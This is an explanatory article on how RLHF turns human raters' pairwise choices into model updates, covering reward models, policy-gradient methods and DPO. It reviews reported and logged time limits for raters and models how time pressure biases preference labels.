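# How time-constrained human raters shape what RLHF-trained language models write

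## How RLHF turns a rater's choice into new token probabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. RLHF changes those probabilities. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a person called a rater picks the one they prefer, and a training algorithm makes text like that answer more probable. Many papers call raters annotators or labelers.

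Developers rely on comparisons because nobody has a formula for a good answer. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Christiano and colleagues first used the method outside language in 2017, training simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from human comparisons. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to text summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI extended it to instructions of almost any kind in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started with GPT-3, a model that predicts internet text, and trained it into InstructGPT. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even the version with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT's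 training sequence of supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning became standard.

### From one prompt to several answers

In supervised fine-tuning, raters write good answers to prompts themselves, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them token by token. For the prompt "Why do bridges have expansion joints?", a rater might write that steel and concrete lengthen in the heat and that the joint leaves them room. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage, some from raters and some from OpenAI's customers. A model trained only on internet text might follow the question with more questions, as on an exam sheet, but after fine-tuning it answers the question.

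The fine-tuned model is the base policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model treated as a probability distribution over answers, and the base policy is the reference point for measuring how far later training moves that distribution.

Comparison requires answers that differ, and they differ because the model draws its tokens at random. Suppose an answer so far reads "Expansion joints are", and suppose, to keep the numbers small, that only three tokens can follow: "necessary" with probability 0.5, "useful" with 0.3 and "crucial" with 0.2. The model computes these probabilities from logits, which are raw scores $z_i$ that can take any value:

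$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a number the developer sets before sampling. At $T=1$ the probabilities stay as they are. At $T=0.5$ "necessary" rises to about 0.66 and "crucial" falls to about 0.11, and as $T$ approaches zero the model writes the same answer every time, which leaves a rater nothing to compare. With a moderate temperature, four draws might give these answers:

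- A: Joints are crucial because steel and concrete lengthen in heat, and the gap keeps the deck from buckling.
- B: Joints are useful for draining rainwater, which stops rust.
- C: the same explanation as A, in a rambling paragraph.
- D: the same explanation as A, with the added detail that a 100-meter steel span grows by half a meter on a hot day.

Answer B gives the wrong reason. The figure in answer D is about ten times too large. Steel lengthens by roughly twelve millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a span of that size gains about five centimeters when the temperature rises 40 degrees.

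### What the choice records

Ouyang and colleagues asked each rater to rank four to nine answers, because a single ranking yields many comparisons, from six pairs for four answers to thirty-six for nine. Other developers show raters two answers and ask them to mark their preference on a scale. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that had no midpoint, so raters couldn't record a tie. The developers still reduced each rating to a win or loss before training.

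If the rater ranks the four answers A, C, D, B, the developer stores six preference labels, one for each pair. Each label records the prompt, the two answers and which one won, but not the rater's reason or how long the rater took. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that both answers in a pair may be wrong. In the pair of D and B, for example, the label favors D, which contains a false number.

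For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, trained them, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The raters still had to guess what a customer meant by a prompt, because they couldn't ask. They put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

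These raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a second rater would have reversed the label on more than a quarter of them. A separate group, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues consider these rates high for such a complex task, and they are close to the 73% that Stiennon's team found among researchers judging summaries. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two raters who both skip the arithmetic in answer D will agree about it.

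### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new answer the policy writes, which adds up to far more scores than raters could supply. Developers therefore train a reward model on the preference labels. It is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number, the score, for a given prompt and answer. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable.

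A label contains no number, only a winner. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between the two, by assuming that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_A \text{ beats } y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the answers, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 0.5 chance of being chosen. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 0.73 chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has a 0.88 chance.

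Training then adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues minimize this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the collection of labels, $y_w$ is the winning answer in a pair, and $y_l$ is the losing one. $K$ is the number of answers the rater ranked, $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs they form, and $E$ is an average. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once.

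Suppose answer A's score is 1 higher than answer D's. A label favoring A gives a loss of 0.31 and a gradient of size 0.27 that widens the gap. A label favoring D gives a loss of 1.31 and a gradient of size 0.73 that narrows it. If raters choose A in 73% of comparisons, these effects cancel and the gap stays at 1. The scores therefore reflect, on a logarithmic scale, how often raters choose each answer over its rivals, and accuracy affects them only to the extent that it affects those choices.

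A reward model's scores also predict the choices of raters it wasn't trained on. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the held-out group. This suggests the models learned preferences that raters share, not just the tastes of a few individuals. Those shared preferences could reflect either good judgment or a common habit, since all five groups worked on the same project under the same instructions.

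### The policy update

In the last stage the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Raters take no part: the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used here came with no human labels. The aim is to maximize

$$J(\pi) = E_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \right]$$

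where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the base policy, $D$ now stands for the collection of prompts, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first term is the reward. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It grows as the policy makes its own answers more probable than the base policy did.

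The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates raters' judgments. It was trained on labels for answers resembling those of the base policy, and a policy that moves far from them can produce text that the reward model overrates. The number $\beta$ sets the optimization strength. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty and lets training push harder toward high reward. Ouyang and colleagues, like many others, write $\beta$ for the penalty's coefficient, which is $1/\beta$ here. They also added a term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF alone had lowered its results on several public benchmarks.

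The algorithm computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better the answer did than the policy's answers usually do. One simple method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), takes each answer's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four new answers about expansion joints and their rewards, after the KL penalty, are 1.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The last three average 0.5, so the first answer has an advantage of +1. The same calculation gives the others advantages of about +0.07, −0.33 and −0.73.

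The update then follows a rule that Lambert gives as the common core of these algorithms:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

In this rule, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $a_t$ is the token the policy wrote at position $t$, $s_t$ is all the text before it, and $A_t$ is the advantage. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ gives a direction of parameter change that makes that token more probable. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

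At a single position, the rule changes the sampled token's logit by the step size times the advantage times one minus that token's probability. Every other token's logit changes by minus the step size times the advantage times that token's probability. Suppose the first of the four answers continued "Expansion joints are" with "crucial". With an advantage of +1 and a step size of 0.5, the logit of "crucial" rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40, the logit of "necessary" falls by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the logit of "useful" falls by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Converting the logits back into probabilities gives the last column.

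| Next token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| necessary | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.41 |
| useful | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.27 |
| crucial | 0.20 | +0.40 | 0.32 |

Had the same answer scored badly, with an advantage of −1, "crucial" would have dropped to about 0.12.

Real training takes much smaller steps, and it changes the model's weights instead of setting logits one by one. Because the same weights serve every prompt, raising the probability of "crucial" in an answer about bridges also changes its probability elsewhere. Ouyang and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each batch of answers can move the policy. It compares a token's new probability with its old one and stops reinforcing the change when the ratio leaves a narrow band. With a band of 20% either way, this batch would stop raising the probability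 of "crucial" once it passed 0.24. The KL penalty applies throughout training. At 0.32 the word's log-ratio to the base policy is nearly 0.5, so with a coefficient $1/\beta$ of 0.1, each use of the word lowers the reward by about 0.05.

### One reward for the whole answer

The answer in this example may have scored well for its explanation of heat and steel, even if no one liked the word "crucial". But the reward model gives one number to the whole answer, and RLOO applies the resulting advantage to every token in it, so "crucial" becomes more probable along with the explanation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used relative of PPO, also applies one advantage to every token, after dividing it by the spread of rewards among the answers to a prompt.

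PPO is a partial exception because it can assign different advantages to different tokens. It trains an additional model, the value function, to predict from each point in the text how much reward the finished answer will receive. This helps locate where an answer became better or worse than expected, although the value function is still trained on a single score for each complete text.

Over many answers, much of this accidental reinforcement cancels out. If "crucial" appears as often in answers with negative advantages as in answers with positive ones of the same size, the increases and decreases in its probability balance. A lasting increase requires answers containing the word to receive slightly higher rewards on average than answers without it. This may happen because raters like the word, or because it tends to lead into the kind of explanation they like. The update is the same in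 both cases, and it adds up over thousands of batches.

Some changes in style come from the algorithm, not from raters. Lambert works through a case in which two answers, four and seven tokens long, have the same advantage. If the developer averages the loss within each answer, as standard GRPO does, each token of the short answer gets a push of 0.25 and each token of the long one a push of 0.14. Averaging over all tokens in the batch makes the pushes equal. Averaging within each answer therefore penalizes each token of a long bad answer less than each token of a short one, so an increase in length isn't necessarily due to raters.

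### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference labels themselves. It relies on a mathematical fact about the KL-penalized objective: for the policy that maximizes it, the reward of an answer equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$, plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Putting this expression in place of the score in the Bradley-Terry loss gives

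$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the base policy, so both ratios are 1 and the formula gives the winner a chance of 0.5. Each step then makes the winning answer more probable relative to the losing one. Suppose training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer D. If $1/\beta$ is 1, the formula gives A a chance of 0.80 and the push weakens. If $1/\beta$ is 0.1, the chance is only 0.53 and training keeps pushing almost as hard as before. Optimization strength thus has the same role as in the version with a reward model.

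The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in DPO too, the label affects every token of both answers. In practice, an RLHF policy writes new answers throughout training, while DPO by default uses a fixed set of answers, often from an earlier model. DPO also has fewer components. According to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, strong results from the open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 helped make preference training a standard step for good open releases.

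### Human comparisons in 2026

Training now uses two other sources of reward besides human choices. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the check can supply the reward. Developers can also turn such checks into preference pairs, with a correct answer as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser. Lambert adds the example of a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. Training on checkable rewards has also changed the algorithm. Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have switched off the KL penalty.

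The other source is AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the rater. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* describes it as cheaper than human rating, though the model inherits raters' biases. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles once and the model rates its own outputs against them.

Developers have not disclosed how much the newest models rely on each of these sources. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data is unknown, and that many new teams do without human data because it costs from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Some of these teams use a ready-made reward model instead. If its makers trained it on human labels, those labels still influence the new team's model, even though the team hired no raters.

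The largest companies still pay people to compare answers, or at least to produce training data. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers it engages through data platforms. It also says that training after pretraining aims to produce an assistant that follows the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how the model should act. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful difference in the training section of the successor's November card.

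OpenAI discloses its sources in broader categories. For GPT-5.6, it said the training data included material from users, human trainers and researchers. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions with products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data from earlier OpenAI models, and data created by vendors and experienced professionals, but has no separate entry for comparisons. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits reinforcement learning for the model's ability to reason at length before answering. None of these statements gives the share of reward that comes from people. That share is probably largest for qualities that no program can verify, such as clarity, tone and the usefulness of an explanation.

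The mathematics of RLHF treats any human comparison used in training as a sample of what people prefer. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain that this assumes the rater has a preference about the answers, the task captures that preference, and combining many raters recovers the true signal. They accept that these assumptions hold reasonably well where one answer is clearly better, and mention in passing that time pressure encourages snap judgments.

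Haste could affect a rater's choice between answers A and D. Their explanations are the same, but D includes an exact-looking figure that a rater can notice in a second, while finding out that it is wrong takes a calculation or a search. The Bradley-Terry loss gives a label chosen in ten seconds the same weight as one chosen in ten minutes, and every later stage builds on the resulting scores.

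## Reports and logs of how long raters get

Developers rarely publish how long their raters spend on a comparison. Most of the known figures come from journalists who interviewed contract raters, mainly people working on Google's chatbots, and from researchers who timed raters in their own studies.

Reading speed gives a way to judge these times. Adults typically read English silently at about 240 words a minute, so two 500-word answers take just over four minutes before the rater has checked anything. If a task allows $T$ minutes and the two answers contain $W$ words in total, the time left for checking and deciding is

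$$C = T - \frac{W}{240}$$

Reading two 500-word answers takes a typical reader about four minutes, which leaves about 26 minutes for checking under a 30-minute limit and about 11 under a 15-minute limit. Halving the limit therefore removes 58% of the checking time, because the reading takes just as long. If the answers contain 25 claims worth looking up, the rater has 62 seconds per claim under the 30-minute limit, 26 seconds under the 15-minute limit and 14 seconds under a 10-minute limit. In three minutes, a typical reader wouldn't finish the second answer.

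### Google's contractors

In 2023, Google released the chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, and outside companies supplied people to rate its answers. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* summarizes an Insider article about raters who had moved from search results to chatbot answers. They picked the better of two answers to a prompt within a time limit of 60 seconds to several minutes, depending on the task. Some told Insider that they had no time to research technical topics, so they guessed. One described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task". A typical reader would need the full 60 seconds to read two 120-word answers, leaving no time to choose between them.

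Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing answers, a figure taken from internal documents. Raters covered subjects from medication doses to state laws. Alba also interviewed six contract workers for Bloomberg. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the contractor Appen, warned Congress in a letter that the pace could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". Stackhouse also said that an automated system flagged raters who took their time. Google disputed this and said that its suppliers decide working conditions, including hours and tasks.

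Besides the deadline, the guidelines that Alba quotes also limited checking. Raters were to look for misleading content "based on your current knowledge or quick web search", and a helpfulness rating didn't require "a rigorous fact check". One example answer dated the Michael Jackson film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines classed as a minor error. A rater who followed these instructions might let a false detail pass even with an extra hour. Google added that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation, for which a short deadline matters less.

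The most detailed account is Varsha Bansal's September 2025 report in The Guardian on raters at GlobalLogic, a company owned by Hitachi. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints it in full. One rater, who joined in early 2024, told Bansal that about six months later her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. She came to doubt the quality of her work.

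Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, described having 10 minutes for each of dozens of tasks a day. Sawyer's work had shifted toward moderating violent and sexual material, so the 10-minute limit wasn't for ordinary comparisons. Sawyer also blamed the pace for anxiety and panic attacks, so deadlines may affect judgment through a rater's state of mind as well as by reducing the time available.

Rebecca Jackson-Artis joined GlobalLogic in fall 2024. At first, Jackson-Artis had no time limit and was told that quality came first. Days later, managers were asking why a task had taken an hour. After two months, a supervisor told Jackson-Artis to "just get the numbers done".

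When two GlobalLogic raters disagreed, they met to agree on a rating. One worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their rating. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence that either rater had checked the response.

The people who spoke to reporters are a small and probably unrepresentative group. Bansal interviewed 10 current and former employees at a time when GlobalLogic had roughly 1,500 raters, and the report of the halved timer comes from one unnamed rater. The Nation (2025) published an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Many of the interviews also took place during labor disputes. According to WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025), more than 200 contractors were laid off in at least two rounds that summer. Raters with a grievance have more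 reason to talk to reporters than raters who find the pace comfortable. But complaints about pace recur across two contractors and two years, and documents as well as testimony support the three-minute deadline for Bard answers.

It is less clear whether these ratings trained the models. Google said in 2023 that such ratings don't directly affect its models' output, and in 2025 that they help measure how well its systems work. If so, they were test results, not preference labels. One GlobalLogic rater described choosing between two responses to a prompt, but that task looks the same to a rater whether the choices are used for testing or training. Google's word "directly" also leaves room for indirect influence. A developer can use test results to decide which version of a model to release, and even in RLHF, preference labels affect the policy indirectly, through a reward model. Neither Alba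 nor Bansal links a deadline to a change in what Bard or Gemini wrote.

### The rule against skipping prompts

How long a check takes depends on what the rater already knows. A cardiologist may spot a wrong dose at once, while someone without medical training might need an hour. According to Android Authority, GlobalLogic used to tell raters who lacked critical expertise for a prompt, in coding or math for example, to "please skip this task".

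In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had stopped letting raters skip prompts outside their expertise. Raters now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini’s AI answers*, raters could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful. Google replied that its raters do many kinds of tasks across many products.

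Bansal spoke to a rater who had recently been asked to check the accuracy of answers to one question on astrophysics and another on math, though he knew nothing about either subject. Under a fixed timer, such a rater gets the same time as an expert but has far more to look up. The required note could help a developer discount such ratings. But if the developer leaves the note out of the preference label, the rater's guess counts as much as an expert's choice.

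### Other laboratories and data vendors

Other laboratories' deadlines are hard to find, although their raters come from a similar workforce. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people who train ChatGPT and Gemini as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time workers with side jobs. Someone who rates answers after a full day's work may hurry regardless of the official time limit.

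AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, treats time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training as parts of a wider lack of control over the work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who spent about five hours a day analyzing, validating and comparing pairs of answers for the platform Outlier. These accounts suggest that the pressures on Google's contractors exist elsewhere, but neither gives a number of minutes to compare.

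### Times that researchers logged or imposed

Researchers can record exactly how long raters take. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories and made six choices about each pair. The students' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The stories averaged about 534 words, so reading both at 240 words a minute takes 267 seconds. To read both in 108 seconds, the fastest student would have had to read at almost 600 words a minute and spend no time on the six choices.

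The researchers kept this student's choices, noting that the student was an English major and professional reader whose pace stayed steady throughout. But steady skimming would produce the same log. They also found that leaving the student out moved the overall results by less than two percentage points. That test could miss careless work, because a careless rater doesn't stand out in a group that barely agrees. The seven students' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.070, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

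For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practicing lawyers to judge AI-written legal work. They encouraged the lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation and, unlike Google under its later rule, let them skip tasks outside their expertise. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, and the median score against a detailed list of criteria took 4.73 minutes. The comparison figure makes the reading look faster than it was, because each lawyer compared the same three documents in all three possible pairs and had already seen both documents by the last pair. Three comparisons at the median pace still take less than six minutes, enough to read about 1,400 words once.

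In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items from a harmlessness dataset and 100 from a helpfulness dataset, with a median of 47 to 48 seconds per judgment. Explaining those judgments aloud afterwards took between four and a half and just over five minutes on average. Raters in *PlaylistEval* (2026) took a median of 7 to 11 minutes to choose between two answers about long videos, with help from software that retrieved the relevant moments and underlined the differences between the answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), a plain choice between two long answers took 419 seconds.

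Other researchers impose short limits on purpose. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) gave two raters two minutes per response to imitate users who judge answers quickly (*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*). Wen and colleagues used limits of three and ten minutes in an experiment on training.

| Source | Task | Minutes per item | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
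| Search Engine Land | Google, 2023: choosing between two chatbot answers | 1 to several | Limit |
| Alba | Google, 2023: auditing answers | As few as 3 | Limit |
| Bansal | GlobalLogic for Google, 2024: reading, checking and rating about 500 words per response | 30, later 15 | Limit |
| Bansal | GlobalLogic for Google, 2024–2025: rating and moderating AI output | 10 | Limit |
| Li and colleagues | Research, 2025: choosing between two answers | 2 per response | Limit |
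| Yang and colleagues | Research, 2026: lawyers comparing two legal documents | 1.9 | Logged median, with 20 as the suggested maximum |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Research, 2026: six choices about two 500-word stories | 1.8 to 7.0 | Logged medians of seven raters |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | Research, 2026: judging helpfulness or harmlessness | 0.8 | Logged medians |
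| *PlaylistEval* | Research, 2026: choosing between two answers about long videos | 7 to 11 | Logged medians |

A shorter time doesn't necessarily mean a more rushed rater. Forty-seven seconds may be plenty for a short exchange, while 11 minutes may be tight for a question about hours of video. The press figures are time limits, whereas most of the research figures are the times people took, and a rater with a 15-minute limit may finish in five. Several of the research times come from evaluations of finished models, where a hurried choice affects a published result but isn't used for training.

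### Timers, quotas, pay per task and voluntary haste

A hard timer ends the task whether or not the rater has finished. It leaves enough time to compare short, simple answers, but it cuts reading time most for long or technical ones, and a rater may have to choose after reading only their openings.

A quota instead limits the average time per task. A rater who must complete 32 tasks in an eight-hour day has an average of 15 minutes for each, but could finish 24 of them in 10 minutes each and spend half an hour on each of the other eight. That flexibility helps only if the rater can tell which tasks need the extra time, and a fluent answer with a false number may look easy to judge. The pressure on Jackson-Artis to raise output worked more like a quota than a timer. Sawyer had both a daily quota and a time limit on each task.

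Raters paid per task are free to take time to check, but every extra minute lowers their hourly wage. Li and colleagues paid $0.25 per completed evaluation, so a rater who takes two minutes over a pair earns $7.50 an hour, and one who takes 30 seconds earns $30. The researchers described payment by the pair as an incentive for careful work, although the fee was the same for careful and careless choices. They did reserve the right to disqualify raters whose judgments were consistently poor, which discourages haste to the extent that the researchers can detect it.

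Unpaid time adds to the pressure. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who averaged 22.7 hours a week on the platform, with about a third of those hours unpaid. A worker paid by the task can recover the income lost to training and other unpaid work only by doing paid tasks faster.

A flat fee has a similar effect. The students who compared stories each received $100 for all 60 pairs. The fastest averaged 131 seconds a pair and so earned about $46 an hour, while a student who averaged 418 seconds would have earned about $14.

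Some raters hurry without any of these pressures. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study typically spent about a tenth of the generous suggested maximum time on each comparison. A longer deadline would have changed little for them, though it could greatly help a rater whose timer runs out halfway through a fact-check. Experience may explain some of the lawyers' speed, as may the task, since comparing two documents is easier than scoring one against a list. Yang and colleagues add that the lawyers may have saved some of the time by taking shortcuts, such as favoring the longer document.

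## What haste does to a choice between two answers

A rater who decides sooner decides on less evidence. If the missing evidence is random, the rater makes more mistakes, but they favor no particular kind of answer. If the missing evidence is always what takes longest to find, such as a wrong number, the mistakes favor answers that look good at a glance. Psychologists have a mathematical model that covers both cases, and they have run many experiments on choice under time pressure, mostly with limits of a few seconds.

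### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model treats a choice between two options as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero, rises with evidence for the first option and falls with evidence for the second. The person chooses the first option if the total reaches an upper boundary, $+a$, and the second if it reaches a lower boundary, $-a$. Over a short time $dt$, the total $E$ changes by

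$$dE = v\,dt + dB$$

Here $v$ is the drift, the average evidence for the first option per unit of time, and $dB$ is random noise with a variance of $dt$. The drift is far from zero when one option is clearly better and zero when the two are equally good.

Suppose the first of two answers is better and the drift is 0.5. In one unit of time, the drift adds 0.5 to the total, while the noise typically moves it by about 1 in either direction. In 16 units, the drift adds 8, but the noise typically moves the total by only about 4, because random steps partly cancel out. Waiting therefore makes the better answer easier to recognize, and the distance to the boundary determines how long the rater waits.

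*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives formulas for the chance of choosing the better answer and for the average time to decide:

$$P(\text{better answer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad E[t] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

With the boundary at 2, the rater takes an average of 3.05 time units and chooses the better answer in 88% of comparisons. With the boundary at 1, the rater takes an average of 0.92 units and chooses the better answer in 73%. Halving the boundary therefore cuts the average decision time by 70% and lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points.

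These times cover only weighing the evidence. The full model adds a fixed time for taking in the options, which for two long answers means minutes of reading.

### Smaller gaps in the same order

The accuracy formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with $2av$ in place of the difference in scores. If the drift equals the difference in quality between two answers, an answer of quality $u$ gets the score $2au$. Answers of quality 1, 0.5 and 0 get scores of 4, 2 and 0 when the boundary is at 2, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 when it is at 1. Haste that lowers the boundary therefore shrinks the gaps between scores without changing their order. Halving every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving the optimization strength, so a developer could in principle undo the change by doubling $\beta$.

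This result requires raters to hurry equally over every comparison. Suppose they hurry only when one answer is long, because reading it has used up their time. Suppose also that a long answer has a quality of 1.1 and two short ones have 1.0 and 0, with the boundary at 0.5 for comparisons that include the long answer and at 2 for the comparison between the short ones. The long answer beats the good short one 52% of the time and the bad one 75% of the time, while the good short answer beats the bad one 98% of the time. If raters compare each pair equally often, the good short answer wins 73% of its comparisons and the long one wins 64%. A Bradley-Terry model would then rank the good short answer first, although the long one is better and wins most of their direct comparisons. A bad long answer would gain from this uneven haste, which moves every long answer's win rate toward 50%.

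### Deadlines

A rater who lowers the boundary settles for less evidence, but still takes longer over some comparisons than others. A deadline gives every comparison the same amount of time. If a rater weighs the evidence until time $T$ and then picks whichever answer is ahead, the chance of picking the better one is $\Phi(v\sqrt{T})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a drift $v$ of 0.5 and 0.92 units of time, that chance is 68%. A rater with a boundary who takes the same time on average has a 73% chance, because they can stop early when the evidence is clear and continue when it is balanced. Raters keep some of this freedom under a quota but lose it under a hard timer.

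A deadline also affects close comparisons most. With the boundary at 2, a choice takes 1.0 units of time on average for a pair with a drift of 2, and 3.9 for a pair with a drift of 0.1. A limit of 2 units would leave most choices about the first pair unchanged and interrupt many about the second. The better answer is still more likely to be chosen, so a deadline alone doesn't change how answers rank.

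People who know a deadline is coming may also change how they decide. Researchers often model a time limit with decision boundaries that move closer together as time runs out, although they disagree about whether people's boundaries actually do this (Chen and Krajbich, 2018, *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*). Teoh, Yao and colleagues fitted such a model to decisions about dividing money (2020, *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*). With a limit of 1.5 seconds instead of 10, the boundaries started closer together and converged faster.

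Lower boundaries can also explain a result in *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure*, where people under tighter limits were less accurate even when they took equally long to respond. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, a related model fitted to people's choices gave both lower thresholds and higher drift rates under time pressure, which suggests that people also processed information faster. Faster processing would make up for part of the lost accuracy.

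### Label noise and systematic bias

Suppose a share $p$ of careful raters would choose answer A over answer B, and that hurried raters record the opposite of their careful choice with probability $e$, whichever answer that choice favors. The share of labels for A is then

$$p' = p + e(1-2p)$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $e$ is 0.2, the share falls to 0.68. This label noise moves the share toward one half, but the share crosses one half only if raters reverse more than half of their choices. Collecting more labels does not restore the original gap, but it does make it clearer that A is ahead.

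Errors that favor one kind of answer behave differently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider a dataset in which a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters under some condition that changes the chance of choosing an answer by $\delta$. If the chance would otherwise be $p_0$, the average over all labels is

$$\bar p = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0+\delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

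With $f=0.2$ and $\delta=0.15$, the average shifts by three percentage points. This shift is a systematic bias, so it doesn't depend on the number of labels. In a sample of 100 independent labels, an even split has a standard error of five points, which makes a three-point shift hard to detect. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to half a point and the shift is easy to detect, but nothing in the labels distinguishes it from a real preference. A larger dataset therefore makes the reward model more certain of a wrong score.

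In the Bradley-Terry model, a shift from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the difference in scores. That is small, but it can reverse a close comparison, for example by turning 49% into 52%, and training can amplify it.

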